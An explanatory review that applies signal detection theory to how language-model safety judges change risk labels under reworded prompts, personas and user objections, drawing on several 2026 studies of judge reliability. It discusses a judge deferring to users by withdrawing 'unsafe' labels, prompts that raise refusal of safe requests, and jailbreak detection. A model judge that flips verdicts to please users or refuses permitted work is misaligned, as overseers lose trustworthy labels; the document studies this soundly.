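# Sensitivity of language models' risk labels to framing, persona and user pressure

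## What is a risk label, and what would a fixed threshold behind it predict?

A risk label is a category such as "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain" that a language model assigns to a text, a plan or an answer. A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. A developer who uses one usually writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and may set a task, a role or some rules. Researchers call a model a judge when its task is to label or score texts, often the output of another model. The same judge can label the same text differently when someone rewords the instructions, gives the model a role, mentions what is at stake or objects to the first verdict. The judge may have become stricter or laxer, but other explanations fit many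 of the same observations. A simple model from psychology distinguishes most of these explanations from one another.

Online services use risk labels for moderation. A model labels each message, and the service blocks those labelled unsafe or sends them to a human reviewer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that evaluations typically treat safety as one dimension with two values. It mentions both specialised classifiers, such as Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, and general-purpose models that take their criteria from a prompt.

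Safety benchmarks, which developers use to compare models, also depend on judges. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The tester sends potentially harmful requests to the model under test, and a second model, the judge, classifies each reply as harmful or not harmful. The main score is the share of replies classified as harmful. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls such judges the primary way to evaluate safety at scale.

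A model can also label its own plans. A coding agent, meaning a model that runs commands on a computer, may have to report whether deleting a folder is safe before doing it. The surrounding software may run the command if the label is "safe" and otherwise wait for a person to approve it, so a single changed label can determine whether the folder is deleted.

### A cut through a graded quantity

Harm is a matter of degree. A reply about lock-picking can name the type of lock, the tool and the exact sequence of movements, and each detail helps a burglar a little more. A model that must label the reply "safe" or "unsafe" needs a threshold, the level of assessed harm or doubt above which it chooses "unsafe".

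Instructions rarely specify the threshold. For example, the twelve judge prompts that Zhang compared all define harm as "specific, actionable information enabling the described harmful behavior", but this definition sets no minimum for how specific the information has to be.

Linguists have studied words that work like this, which they call gradable adjectives. "Expensive", for example, places a thing on a scale, and "the flat is expensive" is true when the price reaches a standard the sentence does not mention. That standard differs between Geneva and Leipzig, and speakers adjust without being told. Kennedy's *Vagueness and Grammar* separates relative adjectives, such as "expensive", from absolute ones, whose plain form ties an object to the minimum or maximum of a scale and is not vague. Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*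 likewise distinguishes absolute standards from those relative to a context.

"Safe" falls between the two. Rotstein and Winter, in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, class it as a "total" adjective, which describes the lack of something, while "dangerous" describes the presence of it. Taken strictly, this would put the threshold at zero, and nothing that carried any danger would be safe, not even a chemistry textbook. To make the label usable, someone has to decide how much danger counts as none. The answer varies with context, much as the standard for "expensive" does, so the same ladder can be safe for a roofer and unsafe for a four-year-old.

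So a change of threshold is not always a mistake. A judge that applied a lower threshold to material for children would be using the label correctly. The change is troubling when the rewording that caused it gives no information about which standard to apply.

### The signal-detection model

Psychologists face the same difficulty when a person has to report whether a faint stimulus was present. Some people answer "yes" more readily than others, so a count of correct answers reflects both that readiness and how well they perceive the stimulus. Signal detection theory separates the two. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* summarises it, the observer receives evidence that varies from trial to trial and answers "yes" when the evidence reaches a level called the criterion. The observer sets this criterion and can adjust it to the harms and benefits of the possible outcomes.

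Carried over to risk labels, the model supposes that a judge arrives at an assessed harm x for each item and assigns "unsafe" when x exceeds a threshold t. The hit rate H is the share of truly harmful items that receive the label. The false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless items that receive it. Two quantities follow from these rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(77.3%) is 0.75. The first quantity, d-prime, measures discrimination, or how far apart the harmless and harmful items lie on the judge's scale, in standard deviations. The second, the criterion c, locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two groups. With a higher c, the judge assigns "unsafe" only at a higher level of assessed harm.

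Counts are enough to compute both. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, which is about people judging whether sentences are acceptable, works through a toy example with 20 hits, 5 misses, 10 false alarms and 15 correct rejections. H is 80% and F is 40%, which gives z-values of 0.842 and −0.253 and a d-prime of 1.095. From the same figures, c is about −0.29, which indicates a leaning towards "yes".

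An invented example shows why it helps to separate d-prime from c. Suppose the assessed harm of harmless items is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that of harmful items with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. With the threshold at 0.75, the judge labels 77.3% of harmful items and 22.7% of harmless ones unsafe. If the threshold rises to 1.25, the rates fall to 59.9% and 10.6%, so the judge misses more harm but raises fewer false alarms. Its d-prime is 1.5 in both cases (0.75 + 0.75 and 0.25 + 1.25), while c rises from 0 to 0.5. Only the threshold has changed, but accuracy on an even mix of the two kinds drops from 77.3% to 74.7%, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the judge had become slightly worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones.

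### What a pure threshold shift predicts

A threshold shift is a change in t while discrimination stays the same. In the example, the items that change label are those with assessed harm between 0.75 and 1.25. All of these flips (changes of label on an unchanged item) go from "unsafe" to "safe". None can go the other way, because an item above the higher threshold is also above the lower one. With an even mix of items, the share labelled unsafe falls from 50% to 35.2%, a drop of 14.8 percentage points (pp). The flip rate, the share of items that flip, is also 14.8%, because no flips cancel out.

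With more than two wordings, the prediction becomes stricter. Every item labeled unsafe under one wording must also be labeled unsafe under every wording that produces more "unsafe" labels. An item that is unsafe under the wording with the fewest "unsafe" labels but safe under another breaks the pattern.

The flips are also concentrated among borderline items, so items at x = 0 and x = 2 keep their labels. Because the assessments have not changed, the ranking of items from least to most harmful stays the same.

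However, the flip rate also depends on how many items lie near the threshold, so it does not measure how far the threshold moved. In the example, the move from 0.75 to 1.25 flips 17.5% of the harmful items. If those items had averaged 4 instead of 1.5, the same move would have flipped about 0.25% of them. A judge can therefore look steady on a test set of mostly flagrant cases even when its threshold moves.

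Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the two formulas to refusals, which are closely related to risk labels. They kept the users' requests the same and varied the system prompt across eight kinds of instruction, such as an emphasis on refusing or on answering, and three degrees of clarity. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a lower c means that a model refuses more readily. Averaged over 13 models, c was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusing prompts for every model.

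The kind of prompt affected discrimination (d-prime) less than it affected the criterion (c). It accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for d-prime. Clearer instructions lowered c from 0.506 to 0.435, and instructions with a default for doubtful cases lowered it to 0.363. The corresponding d-prime values were 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

These results look like threshold shifts, but they concern refusal rather than labelling, and a model may recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. The evidence is also thin for the newest systems, because the three frontier models received only 28 to 30 requests each, while ten other models received 850. A small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted most of the replies into refusals and other responses, and one human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of the 105 replies they checked.

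Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* that a stricter prompt may move the decision threshold, degrade the judge's representation of the items, or do both. They hold that a claim of unchanged discrimination needs an equivalence test rather than just a non-significant difference. In such a test, the researcher states beforehand how small a difference must be to count as none, then shows that the actual difference is smaller. By that standard, the non-significant effect of clarity on d-prime in the refusal experiment (p = 0.136) only suggests that clarity left discrimination unchanged.

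Usami and colleagues' data include a case where the distinction matters. When one judge compared pairs of answers that met the same checklist, it wrongly preferred one answer in 25.8% of calls. A strict prompt reduced that rate to zero. But when there was a small, real difference between the answers, the judge's success at picking the better one also fell, from 94% to 50%, because it now declared ties. A more cautious threshold would produce this pattern. Usami and colleagues conclude that their data are too sparse to establish that the judge's ability to tell answers apart was undiminished.

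*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) set such limits in advance. It tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, changes only the criterion when models answer factual questions. In theory it should, because it changes how the model's internal scores turn into choices but not the scores themselves. The paper measured discrimination as the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Cacioli allowed a change of at most 0.016, but the area grew by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures. The criterion shifted too. Temperature changes the answer that the model generates, so the answers being judged were not the same across temperatures.

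Cacioli also found that the formulas' assumption of equal spread failed in all 42 of his conditions. The evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones, with ratios of spread mostly between 0.52 and 0.84. Whether assessed harm behaves the same way is unknown. If harmful items in the invented example had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, a ratio of 0.67, moving only the threshold from 0.75 to 1.25 would raise the computed d-prime from 1.25 to 1.42. Small changes in d-prime alongside large changes in c are therefore weak evidence that discrimination changed. Cacioli uses the theory to measure performance and does not claim that a language model contains a literal criterion. The same caution applies to x and t here.

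### Other explanations for a changed label

Four other processes can change the label on an unchanged item: random noise, a change in the question, a change in how the judge reads the item, and deference to the person asking. The table applies versions of three of them to the invented example. It has no row for a changed question, because changing the question changes which items count as harmful.

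| What happens | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, threshold at 0.75 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Threshold rises to 1.25 | 59.9% | 10.6% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge assesses every item 0.5 lower | 59.9% | 10.6% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| New wording adds random error with standard deviation 1 | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Judge withdraws 30% of its "unsafe" labels at the user's wish | 54.1% | 15.9% | 1.10 | 0.45 |

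**Random noise.** Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so x can vary each time the same question is asked. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, an item whose assessed harm averages 0.70, just below the threshold of 0.75, is labeled unsafe 40% of the time, and two askings disagree 48% of the time. An item that averages 2.0 practically never changes. Random flips therefore cluster among borderline items, as flips from a threshold shift do, but the direction of the flips distinguishes the two. When someone asks the identical question twice, a change from "safe" to "unsafe" is as likely as the reverse, so the total number of unsafe labels stays the same apart from chance. If a new wording makes the judge more erratic, d-prime also falls, as in the table.

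A new prompt can change the question the model is answering. "Could this text help someone commit a crime?" and "Would this text upset a reader?" can both lead to the label "unsafe", but they concern different quantities. A dry guide to forging invoices would rank above a graphic war memoir on the first question and below it on the second. Switching questions therefore flips labels in both directions, depending on the content, and changes how texts rank. The answer key changes too, so a d-prime computed against the old key means little. Alloula and colleagues distinguish new information in the prompt, which bears on the facts of the case, from a new definition of safety, which bears on the rule. A good judge ought to respond to both, so a flip that follows either one is not evidence of an unsteady threshold.

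The surrounding words may change a model's assessment of an item while its threshold stays fixed. For example, a model in the role of a fraud investigator might take a clumsy invoice email for a scam. If such a change affects only some topics, it reorders the items and can be detected. If it lowers every assessment by the same amount, it produces the same H, F, d-prime and c as a higher threshold, so the two can't be distinguished from the labels alone.

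Research on human perception has the same problem. In one experiment, people reported which way a pattern moved. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* interprets a shift in c there as a bias in perception, arguing that criterion shifts can originate in changed sensory encoding. The evidence for that interpretation was an asymmetry in the participants' brain waves. To support the same interpretation for a judge, a researcher needs something beyond the labels, such as graded scores or the model's internal activity.

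**Deference.** A judge may assess an item as before and apply the same threshold, then report what the user seems to want to hear. In the table, the judge drops 30% of its "unsafe" labels after users object to all of them, regardless of how harmful the items are. All flips go one way and c rises to 0.45, so those two signs alone can't distinguish deference from a threshold shift. But clear-cut items are as likely to flip as borderline ones, which lowers d-prime from 1.5 to 1.1 even though the underlying assessments separate the items as well as before. Deference should also reverse when the user's wish reverses, and disappear when the model can't infer the wish. If the judge gives way mainly on close calls, deference is hard to distinguish from a threshold shift.

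### Paired designs and the noise floor

Testing these predictions requires a paired design, in which the judge labels the same items under both wordings. If each wording were tested on different items, one set may be more harmful than the other, and that difference would look like an effect of the wording when totals are compared. Totals also hide label changes that cancel out. If 100 items in 1,000 go from "safe" to "unsafe" and another 100 go from "unsafe" to "safe", the share of unsafe labels stays the same even though a fifth of the labels changed.

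Usami and colleagues define a judge as a whole configuration: the model version, the template that formats the conversation, the scoring rubric, the method of picking words, the program that extracts the verdict and the system that serves the model. Changing any component makes a new configuration, so a test of wording should compare two configurations that differ only in wording.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses a paired design to study judges that look for bias in passages of text. Each judge's verdict on the clean version of a passage is its baseline, and the flip rate is the share of passages on which its verdict on the noisy version differs. The judges need separate baselines because Llama leans towards one of the two possible directions of bias and Gemma towards the other. The analysis tests whether flips from neutral to biased are as common as flips from biased to neutral,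 since random variation cannot explain a marked imbalance. The baseline removes standing differences between judges, but it removes a judge's own randomness only if the judge would repeat its clean verdict when asked again.

The noise floor is the flip rate when the same question is asked again, and an effect of wording has to exceed it. Suppose that repeating a question flips 60 items in 1,000, 30 in each direction, and that rewording it flips 150, of which 120 go from "unsafe" to "safe". The 90 extra flips all go from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected if the threshold had shifted. If the 150 flips had split evenly between the two directions, added noise or a changed question would explain them better than a threshold shift.

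The noise floor, meaning how often answers change when the same question is repeated, can be high. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of choices went against the majority choice for the question. The flip rate between two askings is higher, since a question on which 14% of choices go against the majority gives different results in about 24% of pairs of askings. The variation was uneven across questions. The medians for the two models were only 4% and 6%, and each model had at least eight questions on which its choice never varied and eight on which more than 20% of choices went against the majority, roughly as expected if noise mattered only near a threshold.

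These figures do not transfer directly to risk labels. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which inflates instability, and Yagubyan shuffled their order between trials, so some of the variation may come from order rather than chance. A floor has to be measured with the same judge, items and kind of question as the effect under study.

A floor is still needed at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always picks its most probable next word. Yagubyan found that this setting reduced inconsistency but did not eliminate it, and lists rounding in the computation and the way the provider batches requests among the possible causes of the rest. Zhang kept the temperature at 0 and states that the study's error margins leave out the judge's randomness, so the study has no floor against which to compare its differences between wordings.

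Zhu (2026) notes in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that agreement across repeats of a single prompt measures only the noise from random word selection. To learn whether verdicts depend on wording, the researcher has to vary the wording, preferably more than once. If one strict prompt is compared with one lenient prompt, a difference in verdicts could come from strictness or from any other difference between the two sentences. With several paraphrases of each, the researcher can check whether the gap between strict and lenient prompts exceeds the gap among paraphrases of the same prompt.

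### Why a high correlation cannot rule out a shift

Researchers often check a judge by correlating its scores with people's scores, or with its own scores under another prompt. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, but it can change the labels. In the invented example, subtracting 0.5 from every score gives new scores that correlate perfectly with the old ones, yet 14.8% of the labels at a fixed cut of 0.75 change. Raising the cut by 0.5 and keeping the scores the same changes the same labels, and the correlation is again perfect.

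Zhu reports a real case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. The correct marks were known by construction. The model's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct ones but were too high by 0.46 points on average, because it credited 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. With a pass mark of six points, one pass-or-fail decision in ten was wrong. The leniency is visible in the two error rates but barely affects the correlation.

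*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, makes the same point about grading. A judge that is stricter or more lenient than human graders by a constant amount can still correlate highly with them, even when its scores are far from theirs, so the benchmark reports agreement on pass-or-fail decisions separately.

A low rank correlation is still informative. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judge models score the same 200 samples and measured their agreement on both the scores and the ranking of samples. If the judges had only used different parts of the scale, they would have agreed on the ranking but not on the scores. Agreement was low and nearly identical on both measures, which points to real disagreement about which samples were better. Similarly, if one judge's ranking is scrambled when the wording changes, that counts against a pure threshold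 shift. If the ranking stayed the same, it would not show whether the threshold had moved.

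## How much do verdicts change when the judge's instructions are reworded?

In Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of one model's replies that the judge labelled harmful from 13.3% to 37.5%, even though the replies, the judge and the definition of harm stayed the same. Much of this change looks like a lower threshold for labelling a reply harmful, but a single shift in threshold does not explain all of it. Most of the change came from requests about copyright.

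### Twelve prompts with one definition of harm

Zhang took the requests from HarmBench, a standard test set of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violation. Six models each answered every request once: DeepSeek V3, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet then served as the judge and labelled every reply, including its own, as "harmful" or "not harmful" under each of 12 prompts, which made 28,812 judgments.

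The prompts differ in structure and framing. An atomic prompt has the judge split the reply into separate claims and label the reply harmful if any claim gives actionable, dangerous information. A holistic prompt has it assess the reply as a whole against a rubric. Half the prompts of each kind give the judge an expert persona, such as "senior AI safety evaluator", and the other half only describe the task. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations, meant to be equivalent.

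The table gives Zhang's results for the six prompts without a persona, as the percentage of each model's replies that the judge labelled harmful.

| Prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, wording 1 | 21.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Atomic, wording 2 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Atomic, wording 3 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
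| Holistic, wording 1 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Holistic, wording 2 | 20.3 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Holistic, wording 3 | 37.5 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

Across all 12 prompts, DeepSeek V3 had the largest swing (the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates), at 24.2 pp (95% CI 20.4 to 28.7). The swing was 18.6 pp for GLM-5, 17.1 for Sonnet and 13.8 for Kimi K2.5, but only 4.2 for MiniMax M2 and 2.1 for GPT-4.1.

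Most of this variation was already present among prompts with the same structure and framing. For DeepSeek V3, the share of replies labelled harmful was 13.3% under one wording of the atomic prompt with a persona and 33.3% under another, a gap of 20.1 pp before rounding. The largest gap between prompts that differed only in wording averaged 10.8 pp over the six models, compared with 13.4 pp across all 12 prompts. Switching structure or framing made less difference. The judge labelled 13.6% of replies harmful under holistic prompts and 10.7% under atomic ones, and 11.4% with the expert persona and 12.9% without it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of wording, because a gap between extremes tends to be larger than a difference between averages.

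The third wording usually produced the highest rates, and the reason is unclear. Its rates were also higher in the prompts that had no persona, which Zhang's explanation doesn't cover. Zhang points to the personas, since the third wording calls the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" and the other two use different titles. Among the prompts with no persona, the first atomic prompt is "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and the third is "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". The two have the same meaning, yet DeepSeek V3's rate was 14 pp higher under the third. Zhang prints these system prompts in the appendix but only describes the user messages sent with them, so a difference between those messages could also be responsible.

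### Copyright and the ranking of models

Across the 12 prompts, the share of replies labelled harmful varied by 39.6 pp for copyright requests. It varied much less for misinformation (5.4 pp), chemical and biological topics (4.3 pp), cybercrime (3.5 pp), illegal activities (3.1 pp) and general harm (1.6 pp). It did not vary for harassment, but the judge never labelled a harassment reply harmful under any prompt, so there may have been no replies near the threshold. The cybercrime result is more informative because the judge labelled 15% of those replies harmful on average, and the rate still varied by only 3.5 pp.

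Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate rises from 5.7% under the most lenient prompt to 17.6% under the strictest, a difference of 11.9 percentage points. The other six categories together account for at most about 2.7 points of that, so copyright, with 100 of the 400 requests, accounts for more than three-quarters.

Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether many of these replies are harmful, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. The definition of harm may also be part of the problem. It counts a reply as harmful if it contains actionable information that enables a harmful behaviour, which fits instructions for making a poison. But a reply that reproduces a page of a novel enables nothing further, because the copying is itself the violation. A judge has to stretch the definition to cover such a case, and small differences in wording may change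 how it does so, which would alter the question it is answering rather than its threshold for harm.

The prompts also affected the models' safety ranking. Zhang compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The mean was 0.89, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.96. This means that, on average, slightly less than one of the 15 pairs formed by the six models changed order between two prompts. DeepSeek V3 came last under every prompt, but the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet was much less stable. When Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times, which of the two ranked as safer depended on the prompt in 83.6% of the samples.

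A change in the judge's threshold for calling a reply harmful can change how models rank, even if the judge is just as good at telling more harmful replies from less harmful ones. Under the first atomic prompt with a persona, the judge labelled 3.9% of replies harmful for both GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Under the third holistic prompt with a persona, it labelled 5.2% of GPT-4.1's replies harmful and 17.7% of Kimi K2.5's. A lower threshold would produce this gap if Kimi K2.5 gave many borderline replies and GPT-4.1 gave mostly clear refusals and a few flagrantly harmful answers.

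### Does one moving threshold fit the results?

The same judge assessed the replies of all six models. If a new wording only lowered the judge's threshold for calling a reply harmful, the harmful rate would rise or stay the same for every model, so it could not rise for one and fall for another.

The third wording mostly passes this test. It gave the highest rate in all four combinations of structure and framing for five models. Its margins were often above 5 pp for DeepSeek V3, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet, but only 0.2 to 1.3 pp for GPT-4.1. The exception was MiniMax M2, where the third wording gave the lowest rate among the atomic prompts without a persona. So among prompts of the same structure, a threshold that moves with the wording describes the larger changes well.

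A single threshold on a fixed scale of harm cannot explain the results when the prompt's structure changes. Going from atomic to holistic prompts raised the average rate for five of the models, with or without a persona, but lowered it for MiniMax M2. Under the first wording without a persona, for example, DeepSeek V3's rate rose from 21.1% to 31.8% while MiniMax M2's fell from 4.2% to 0.5%. Under the third wording, GLM-5's rate also fell, from 26.6% to 23.0%, while the rates for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5 rose.

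MiniMax M2's rate may have fallen under holistic prompts because its few doubtful replies were refusals that let slip a useful detail. An atomic prompt makes that detail decisive, while a holistic prompt lets the refusal outweigh it. The opposite could happen with a long reply in which no single claim is dangerous but the whole is harmful. Zhang does not report which replies changed label, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the rewording again changed the question, since asking whether any part of a reply does harm ranks replies differently from asking whether the whole reply is harmful.

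The totals don't show whether verdicts on individual replies flipped in both directions, but Zhang's agreement figures allow an estimate. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.62 over the 66 pairs of prompts. If all the flips between any two prompts had gone the same way, the published rates would imply an average of about 0.76, assuming that kappa was computed over the replies of all six models together. An average of 0.62 corresponds to disagreement on roughly 8% of replies, with about one flip in five going against the overall direction. Most flips would then be consistent with a shift in the judge's threshold, and the others could come from noise or from the judge interpreting the reply differently.

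Zhang also ran a supplementary test in which three judges received different prompts. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of replies harmful under the four prompts in the third wording, Sonnet labelled 7.9% harmful under the first two atomic wordings, and MiniMax M2 labelled 8.6% harmful under the first two holistic ones. GLM-5 had the highest rate, but it also had the wording that produces the most harmful labels. Sonnet averaged 17.0% on the same four prompts in the main experiment, so GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two. Comparing judges that received different prompts can easily put them in the wrong order.

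None of this shows which prompt is right, because no human labelled the replies. The main results also rest on one judge, one test set and one reply per request. In 4.6% of cases the software could not extract a verdict from the judge's output. Zhang excluded these cases and found that counting them as safe or as harmful did not change the conclusions, although MiniMax M2's swing rises from 4.2 to 8.8 pp if they count as harmful. The paper is a preprint, and some of its figures do not match. The swing for GLM-5 is 18.6 pp in the main results but 6.4 pp in the check on extraction errors, and the category averages imply an overall harmful rate of about 9.4%, compared with 12.2% in the results by model. The swing for DeepSeek V3 differs by less than 1 pp between the two tables that report it.

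### Rewording a prompt and repeating it

Zhang's experiment has no noise floor, but random flips could not have produced the large swings because they mostly cancel out in the totals. If 5% of the labels on 400 replies changed at random, the harmful rate would typically move by about 1 percentage point. The lack of a noise floor matters more for smaller effects, such as the flips that went against the overall trend.

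In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much verdicts change when the instruction stays the same and when it is reworded. They gave 25 judges 880 items from existing datasets and had each judge assess every item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. The tasks, none of which concerned safety, were to decide whether a statement was true, which of two passages was more relevant to a query, which of two answers was better, and how coherent a summary was on a scale from 1 to 5.

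Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did on all four tasks. The additional loss averaged 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for the choice between answers and 3.4 for relevance. These averages leave out cases in which a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. Models from the same company share much of their training, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped the judges by company. After this grouping, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful in practice.

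A version of Claude Sonnet gave the same verdict on factual statements 99.0% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 95.2% of the time when it was reworded. Other judges were much less consistent. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating on 67.0% of summaries when the instruction was repeated and on 61.6% when it was reworded. Without the repeated runs, the rewording would have seemed to change the ratings of 38.4% of the summaries, but 33.0% changed even when the instruction stayed the same.

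Coherence was the least stable task and the one that depends most on unstated thresholds. Rating a summary from 1 to 5 requires four cut-offs, and an instruction such as "rate the coherence" specifies none of them. The number of possible answers does not fully explain the instability, since coherence still showed the largest loss when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to two values. They could not rule out that the implicit thresholds shift, or that a judge may not treat "factually correct" and "accurate" as synonyms. They withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one instruction reversed the question, which inflated the disagreement for every judge.

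*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) defines three measures that would help separate these explanations for safety labels. The excess flip rate is the share of verdicts that change under a rewritten policy minus the share that change when the judge reruns identical input at temperature 0. The directional ratio is the proportion of flips that go from "unsafe" to "safe" when a lenient version of the policy replaces a strict one. The third measure counts flips on clear items when the rewritten policy is certified as equivalent to the original. If rewording only shifts the judge's threshold, the directional ratio should be close to 1 and few clear items should flip.

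### Rewording the text that the judge assesses

Rephrasing the text under assessment can also change a judge's label, even when the instructions stay the same. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes software that generates such variants automatically. In preliminary experiments with four judges and four benchmarks, one of them on safety, changes in formatting, phrasing or length caused failures, and no judge was reliable in every setting.

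Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on safety in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They collected 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered them all. The researchers then translated the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. For the regulated fields, they also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each English answer in ten ways, for instance more formally, more briefly or with the verdict first. Six judges, using one fixed prompt, replied yes or no to six questions about each answer, including whether it was safe.

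On the rewritten answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety labels in 77.9% of comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 84.8%, and the other four judges in 97.5% to 98.9%. A higher match rate did not necessarily mean that a judge was better at recognising the same answer in different words. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched 98.9% of the time because it called nearly every answer safe. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.13, compared with 0.65 for Haiku.

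The labels were more reliable when the harm was overt. Across the six languages, alpha for the safety question ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 on requests about violence and crime. In the regulated fields, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for five judges and could not be calculated for GPT-4o-mini, which gave the same label every time. One of the judged responses, written by GPT-4o-mini, predicted a woman's credit score in a single sentence without any warning. Gemini labelled the English version safe and the Hindi translation unsafe, citing the missing warning. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

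Different judges agreed even less with one another. On the English answers about violence and crime, alpha for the safety question was 0.60. In the regulated fields it was −0.04, no better than chance, although the labels matched 73.8% of the time. Much of this disagreement came from Haiku, which labelled most of the answers unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice. The prompt gives some support for this, since its examples of unsafe content include "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences", which, read literally, covers many of the answers. The other judges seem to have given this clause less weight, so at least part of the disagreement reflects different interpretations of the rule rather than differences in how strictly the judges applied the same interpretation.

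These results are weaker evidence of unstable labels than they may appear. Vishnubhotla and colleagues left every judge at its default temperature and did not ask the same question twice, so some of the flips must be noise. Two of the ten rewritings also made the answer's recommendation stronger or weaker. A confident recommendation to grant a loan may be riskier than a hedged one, so a judge could be right to label them differently.

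### A check that found moderate to high correlations

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tested a reworded safety prompt in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* and considered the result reassuring. Their method trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, and they used GPT-4o as the judge. It scored the full output, the final response alone and the written reasoning before the response, each from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (maximally harmful). The researchers then rephrased the scoring instructions, for example by changing "safety classifier" to "automated safety assessor", and correlated the two sets of scores.

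The correlation between the judge's scores under the two prompts was 0.91 for responses, 0.67 for full outputs and 0.58 for reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that the judge behaves consistently across prompts. The result for responses partly supports this, since responses that scored high under one prompt generally scored high under the other. The result for full outputs supports it less, because the scores under one prompt account for only 44% of the variation in the scores under the other.

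Because they are correlations, the three figures can't rule out a uniform shift in the scores, which would matter because Hu and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.5 when they choose training examples. But the lower values for full outputs and reasoning point to something besides such a shift, either noise or a real change in how the judge assessed particular outputs. Without repeated runs of the original prompt, we can't tell how much was noise. GPT-4o also gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each output was harmful. Comparing those verdicts under the two prompts would have given the flip rate directly, but Hu and colleagues report only the correlations.

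## Do the description of a risk and the order of a question change the label?

A reversed question was one of the flaws in the benchmark version that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reversed questions on purpose, asking 14 judges both whether each item has a property ("is the text toxic?") and whether it lacks it ("is the text non-toxic?"). A judge should answer yes to one question and no to the other, but every judge failed to do so on some items.

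### Toxic, non-toxic, both or neither

Two of the four tasks concerned safety. One was detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. The judges read 300 replies to prohibited requests and said whether each reply provided, or avoided, concrete guidance towards the prohibited goal. The other was detecting toxicity in 1,000 texts, about half of them toxic. The remaining two tasks were to say whether an answer was true and whether a sentence was grammatical, with 1,000 items each. The judges reasoned briefly before answering, and the temperature was 0 where the model allowed it.

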